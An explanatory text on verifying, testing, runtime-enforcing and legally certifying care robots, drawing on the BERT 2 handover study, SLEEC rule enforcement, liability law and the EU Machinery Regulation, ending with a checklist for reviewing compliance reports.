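The paper's medical example shows how the semantic gap can harm a patient. AI Clinician recommends fluids and drugs for people with sepsis, using 48 recorded variables to assign each patient to one of 750 states. A doctor may see at a glance that a patient already has too much fluid, but the software has only the electronic record and might recommend more. Machine learning does not close the gap, because developers who no longer have to specify the behaviour in detail must instead show that the system learned what people intended.

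A person is normally to blame only if they had control over what happened and could have foreseen the likely result. Ignorance is no excuse if it comes from negligence. A compliance check can narrow the responsibility gap, because a manufacturer that has a counterexample in its files cannot claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

Burton and colleagues also suggest reflective equilibrium, a method from moral philosophy. People from several disciplines judge borderline cases, compare their judgements with their principles and with what is technically possible, and revise both until they fit together. They might consider whether the care robot may ever call for help after a refusal. The method gives the designers more control over what they build, but Burton and colleagues accept that it does not settle who is responsible for events after the design phase.

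Comparing a robot with a human carer shows the liability gap. Under English law as the group described it in 2019, an employer has to pay compensation if an employed carer negligently leaves a user on the floor, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. A robot is not a legal person and cannot be negligent, so the user has to prove that the care provider was careless, or that the manufacturer was careless or sold a defective product.

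Passing the check can make it harder for the user to win a claim. Burton and colleagues explain that it is hard to argue that a product is defective if it meets the relevant safety standards, and that compliance with minimum standards is generally evidence against negligence. A manufacturer also has a defence if the defect arose after the product left its hands, which matters for robots that keep learning. The user could lose her claim partly because the robot passed a check based on the assumption that its fall detector was always right.

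The group proposes a law that would make whoever uses an autonomous system liable for its mistakes, as if the system were their employee. Otherwise, care providers could reduce their liability by replacing people with less safe robots. A separate UK law already makes insurers liable for accidents caused by automated vehicles. The EU's newer liability rules also help victims by letting courts presume a defect in some cases. In a country without such rules, an assessor can ask before a care robot is deployed who would pay if it missed a fall and nobody was at fault, and ask to see the insurance policy.

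## Testing the built robot and enforcing the rules in use

A model checker verifies only a model of the robot, so someone still has to test whether the built robot behaves the same way. Once the robot is in use, other software can keep checking its behaviour against the rules and intervene when necessary, but that software needs testing too.

### Turning the model into tests

Engineers can compare a robot with its model in two ways. They can take a trace from the model, recreate its inputs around the robot, and compare the robot's actions and their timing with the trace. They can also record the robot, translate the log into the model's events, and check whether the model could have produced the same sequence. If it could not, either the model is wrong or somebody has changed the program, even if the robot broke no rule.

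Testers can use the rules and old counterexamples to choose which traces to try first. The table gives tests for the repaired fall rule, which requires a call within four minutes but bans the call for one minute if a responsive user refuses.

| Source of the test | What the tester does | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Main part of the rule | Falls and agrees to a call | Call within four minutes |
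| Exception | Falls and refuses | Not call for one minute |
| Edge of the exception | Falls and does not answer | Call within four minutes |
| Late-call counterexample | Falls just after the robot starts to fetch ingredients, then agrees | Call within four minutes |
| Conflict with the smoke rule | Falls, refuses, and sets off the smoke alarm 30 seconds later | Wait until the first minute is over, then call within two minutes of the alarm |

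Each test needs many variations, because the robot might handle a fall beside the table but not one behind it. Software can generate these variations. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, used a model checker to produce a sequence of human actions, then filled in details such as the robot's starting pose and the force of a person's pull. Engineers usually run the variations in simulation first, where nobody can get hurt, then repeat the most informative ones on the robot.

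### A handover that three methods judged differently

Webster and colleagues studied BERT 2, a humanoid upper body that picks up a table leg and holds it out to a person. The robot should let go only if its sensors show that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling. They set a target of 95% successful handovers for a factory and 60% for a research laboratory. They then estimated the success rate with a probabilistic model checker, a simulator and physical trials.

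| | Formal model | Simulation | Physical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 100.0% | 80% | 88% |
| After corrections | 88.0% | 87.8% | 88% |

The first formal model assumed that people always did their part and that each sensor was right 95% of the time. The modelled robot could keep taking readings for up to 100 seconds, so it nearly always got three good ones. The model also did not allow for the robot dropping the object, but in the simulator the object slipped from the robot's hand in 20 of 100 runs.

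The team then had the real robot grasp and carry the object 100 times, and the robot dropped it three times. One estimate of the grip had therefore been too high and the other too low. In the main trials, ten volunteers each attempted ten handovers. Seven of the 12 failures occurred because the robot did not register a gentle pull, three because it lost track of the object, and two because its grip failed.

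To correct the simulator, the team used more realistic materials and joint limits, added tracking errors and allowed weaker pulls. Correcting the formal model was harder. When the team entered the measured sensor error rates, the result stayed close to 100%, because the rates described whole handovers but the model applied them to single readings. The team changed the model so that it read each sensor once per handover. It also added grip failures and a rare software crash, which gave:

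(1 − 7/98) × (1 − 3/98) × (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.880

The robot therefore met the research target but not the factory target. If the team had compared only the pass-or-fail results for the 60% target, all three methods would have matched from the start and nobody would have looked for these mistakes.

The final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team had corrected the model and the simulator using data from the same trials. New trials with new volunteers would have shown whether the corrected versions could predict results accurately. The comparison was more useful for finding faults. The crash, for example, happened once in 500 simulated runs and never in the physical trials. It occurred when the motion planner did not respond in time and the control program had no code to handle the delay.

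The team also checked other requirements, with less agreement.

| Requirement | Physical trials passed | Simulated runs passed | Formal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not hand over if the person is not ready | **never tested** | 53 of 53 | passed |
| Hand over if the person is ready | 88 of 98 | **446 of 446** | 88.0% |
| Start at restricted speed | 78 of 98 | 437 of 500 | not modelled |
| Keep the hand below 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | 90 of 90 | **never tested** | not modelled |

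The perfect score for handing over to people who were ready came from a poor definition of "ready". The simulator's monitor counted a person as ready only if the robot's sensors also registered them as ready, so a sensor error could never count as a failure.

The study also provides little evidence about how the robot behaves when a person isn't ready. Every volunteer was ready in every physical trial. The formal model assumed that people were always ready and that the sensors never reported readiness falsely, so its pass showed almost nothing about this case. A robot that lets go too early could drop a table leg on somebody's foot, and we can't estimate from this study how often that would happen.

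Farrell and colleagues describe a newer project in which engineers injected faults to test software monitors on the debris-grasping arm mentioned earlier. The monitors checked for violations of requirements on matters such as contact location and force, and they detected injected faults. A care robot's engineers could inject the same faults into the built robot as into its model.

### How much a run of clean trials proves

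Suppose a robot fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A robot that failed more often than the bound would fail at least once in more than 95% of such test series.

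| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A series of 100 clean trials can easily miss a rare fault like the BERT 2 crash. If the crash happens once in 500 handovers, there is an 82% chance that it won't occur in 100 trials.

Ruling out rare failures takes a long time. At five minutes each, 30,000 staged falls would take 2,500 hours. The handover simulator needed about 69 seconds per run, so 30,000 runs would take 24 days on one laptop.

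A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a team with one failure needs roughly 470 trials to support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1%. If the team repairs the fault instead, the count starts again because the earlier trials tested the unrepaired robot. A team can get a clean record by discarding failed trials as operator errors, so the test report should list every trial and the reason for each exclusion.

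The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Three hundred falls by the same actor in the same room are closer to one trial repeated 300 times than to 300 independent trials. In the handover study, one volunteer accounted for four of the 12 failures. Eight of the ten volunteers had experience in robotics, and all of them practised until they had completed three handovers in a row. The 88% success rate therefore applies to people who know the robot and want the handover to succeed. A confused user who has never practised might do much worse.

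Simulated runs support a claim about the real robot only for faults that the simulator can reproduce. The first handover simulator did not reproduce the sensing errors, so any number of clean runs would have revealed nothing about them. It was better suited to finding faults in the control software, because the same code ran in the simulator and on the robot.

A failure in simulation is always a reason to investigate, but a success should count only after new physical trials have shown that the simulator predicts the main failure rates. Even then, the report should list simulated and physical trials separately, because adding 30,000 simulated falls to 300 physical ones would suggest a bound of 1 in 10,000 that only the simulator supports.

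### Enforcing the rules while the robot works

Tests cannot cover every situation, so engineers may add runtime enforcement, which checks the rules while the robot works and replaces behaviour that would break them. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built such a system for SLEEC rules in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*. In their example, nine rules govern a humanoid robot that guides diabetes patients through exercises and meals in a rehabilitation centre.

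1. A monitor turns sensor data into conditions that the rules can use. For example, a room at 26°C or above counts as too warm.
2. When a condition changes, the enforcer evaluates the rules. They are stored as an Abstract State Machine, a formal model made up of "if ... then" updates that software can run directly.
3. If a rule applies, the enforcer selects the required response.
4. An executor translates the response into tasks, and the robot's own control software carries them out in place of what it had planned.

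If a visitor without permission asks for a patient's medical data, the robot withholds the data and explains why. If a patient is in REM sleep at mealtime, the robot lets him sleep and informs a nurse. If he is at risk of low blood sugar, the robot must alert the nurse instead.

The team ran 750 test cases with random conditions, and the enforcer chose the expected response every time. By the 3/n rule, the rate of wrong choices under such conditions is probably below 0.4%. But the test software supplied the conditions and stood in for the robot's sensors and actuators, so the tests checked only the enforcer's logic.

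The enforcer ran on a separate computer and communicated with a small wheeled robot over Wi-Fi. After conditions changed, the robot received the response in 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. This delay hardly matters for a phone call but would matter for a protective stop, which should not depend on Wi-Fi in any case.

In a further 5,500 test cases, the time to evaluate the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. Rule sets of realistic size took only a few milliseconds. The team also tried one rule on ARI, a humanoid robot, but that prototype does not yet implement time limits, so it could not enforce the care robot's four-minute rule.

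### What enforcement cannot repair

An enforcer can apply a rule correctly even when the rule itself is bad. The rule that De Sanctis and colleagues tried on the ARI robot applies when a patient is not exercising during a training session. Its exceptions are nested, so each one applies only if all the earlier ones do.

| The patient | Response |
|---|---|
| Has done all the repetitions | Show the next exercise after a minute |
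| Has done too few | Encourage the patient |
| Has done too few and has already had encouragement | Ask on the screen what the patient wants to do |
| Has done too few, has already had encouragement and has a physical problem caused by the exercises | Suspend the session and alert the nurse |
| **Has done too few and has such a problem, but has had no encouragement yet** | **Encourage the patient** |

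In the last case, the robot urges somebody who may be in pain to continue. The team chose the order so that the robot would not interrupt a session when a patient merely lacked motivation, and it acknowledges that the robot's ordinary program should deal with severe problems. But the test would count the encouragement as correct, and a reviewer who saw only "750 out of 750" would not know that the enforcer depends on other software here. The four experts who reviewed the rules were academics in computing-related fields, and a physiotherapist might have objected to this row.

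Missing rules also limit this enforcer, because it acts only when a rule's condition holds and does not check every command the robot issues. It relies on the robot's sensors too, so it cannot respond to a fall that the detector missed.

The robot must also be able to carry out the response. De Sanctis and colleagues require it to reach a stable state in which it can safely change what it is doing. If the ALMI robot needs three minutes to stop fetching, the emergency call may come late even if an enforcer orders it at once. Engineers should therefore include the enforcer and its delays in the behaviour model, then check the whole system again.

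### Changes after approval

An approval applies to a particular robot, program, rule set and place. The table shows what a team should repeat when one of them changes.

| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Decision software | The robot interrupts tasks in a new way | The model, the check against every rule, and the tests from old counterexamples |
| Retrained detector | A new version of the fall detector | Error measurements and physical trials; the model check still stands if the detector's events and timing are unchanged |
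| Site | A flat with poor phone reception | The choice of requirements, the assumptions about the environment, and trials in the flat |
| User preference | A longer wait after a refusal | The search for conflicts and gaps, then the check of the robot against the new rules |
| Hardware | A heavier gripper | The risk assessment, stopping and stability tests, and any timings in the model |

Small changes to preferences can have surprising effects. If a user wants the robot to wait three minutes instead of one after a refusal, the conflict with the smoke rule returns whenever the alarm sounds within a minute of her fall.

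De Sanctis and colleagues designed their system so that an administrator can upload new rules while the robot is running, without changing its main program. This makes it easy to adapt a robot to a new user, but also to bypass the original approval. The signature on the robot's workflows does not cover the rule file, so that file needs its own signature and approval.

### Substantial modification under the Machinery Regulation

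The European Union's Machinery Regulation has a legal test for changes to a machine after somebody has sold it or put it into service. A physical or digital change is a "substantial modification" if it meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- As a result, the machine needs either new guards or protective devices that require a change to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

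The 2026 Omnibus does not appear to have changed this definition, since Certifico's *Regulation on machinery* (2026) lists the Omnibus's amendments under other articles. According to Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, whoever makes a substantial modification legally becomes the manufacturer and must repeat the conformity assessment and affix the CE marking.

Suppose a care provider fits its robot with a longer arm that the manufacturer had not planned for, and then needs a counterweight to stop the robot from tipping over. This is probably a substantial modification, so the care provider takes on the manufacturer's duties. Changing the time of a meal reminder is not a substantial modification.

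A new fall detector that misses more falls makes the user less safe, but it may not require a guard, a protective device or better stability, so it could fail to meet the definition of a substantial modification. The team should still measure the detector's error rate and repeat the trials, because failing to meet the definition means only that this legal trigger for a new conformity assessment does not apply.

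Planned updates also fall outside the definition, which gives manufacturers a reason to describe their plans broadly. The manufacturer should state what an update may change, such as the top speed, and within what limits. An assessor should not accept a plan that lists only "future software updates".

### Logs and incident reports

A useful log records the versions of the program and rules that were running, the values of the measures when a rule applied, the response the rule required, and what the robot did and when. Webster and colleagues replayed recordings of their physical trials through the same monitors they had used in simulation. Engineers can do the same with recordings from a deployed robot, and also apply a new rule to old recordings to see how often it would have mattered.

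The recorder itself needs testing, because recording errors made the handover team lose up to seven verdicts on some requirements. Webster and colleagues also recommend measuring speeds and distances with independent sensors in real assessments, since their monitors relied on the robot's sensors.

The log should also record the enforcer's interventions. If the enforcer has to override the same planned action every day, the engineers should repair the planner, because the robot would perform the action if the enforcer missed it once.

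After an incident, the team should find the earliest step that could have prevented it. If a user falls in the hall, out of the camera's view, the team may have built the model on the assumption that the robot can see every fall. It would correct that assumption, add the hazard to the catalogue and stage a fall in the hall. The team should investigate near misses the same way, because it can learn from them without anyone being hurt and they are usually more common than accidents.

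Reports can also influence the law. Every five years, EU member states must send the Commission data on accidents and known close calls involving certain categories of machinery. The Commission uses this data when deciding which categories need stricter conformity assessment. Calinescu and colleagues similarly expect that applying general AI principles to particular systems will expose gaps in the principles.

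### A procedure for reviewing a compliance report

A reviewer should work through the report in the order below, because a serious fault in an early row can make the later evidence irrelevant. It also helps to choose the rule whose failure would hurt somebody most and trace it from its legal or ethical source to the physical trials.

| | Ask for | Stop approval if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The exact robot, program, rule set, site and intended users | The team assessed a different version from the one it will deploy |
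| 2 | The catalogue, with sources, editions and reasons for exclusions | An applicable legal requirement or a known serious hazard has no entry |
| 3 | The rules, the people who approved them, and the results of the search for conflicts and gaps | A conflict remains, or nobody has confirmed what the exceptions mean |
| 4 | The behaviour model and its assumptions about people and equipment | The model leaves out something a safety rule depends on, or nobody has tested an important assumption |
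| 5 | The result for every rule, with a trace showing that its trigger can occur | A violation remains, or the team counts an unfinished check or a vacuous pass as a pass |
| 6 | Documents that support the questionnaire answers | A critical requirement fails, whatever the total score |
| 7 | Sensor error rates, measured in conditions like those at the site | A safety rule relies on a sensor with no relevant error rate |
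| 8 | All trials, with physical and simulated results listed separately | A severe failure has no explanation, or the software has changed since the trials |
| 9 | The enforcer's rules, its longest delay, and tests in which it loses power or its connection | Safety depends on the enforcer and nobody has tested what happens when it fails |
| 10 | The plan for changes, logs and incidents | Nobody has the authority and the duty to withdraw the robot from use |
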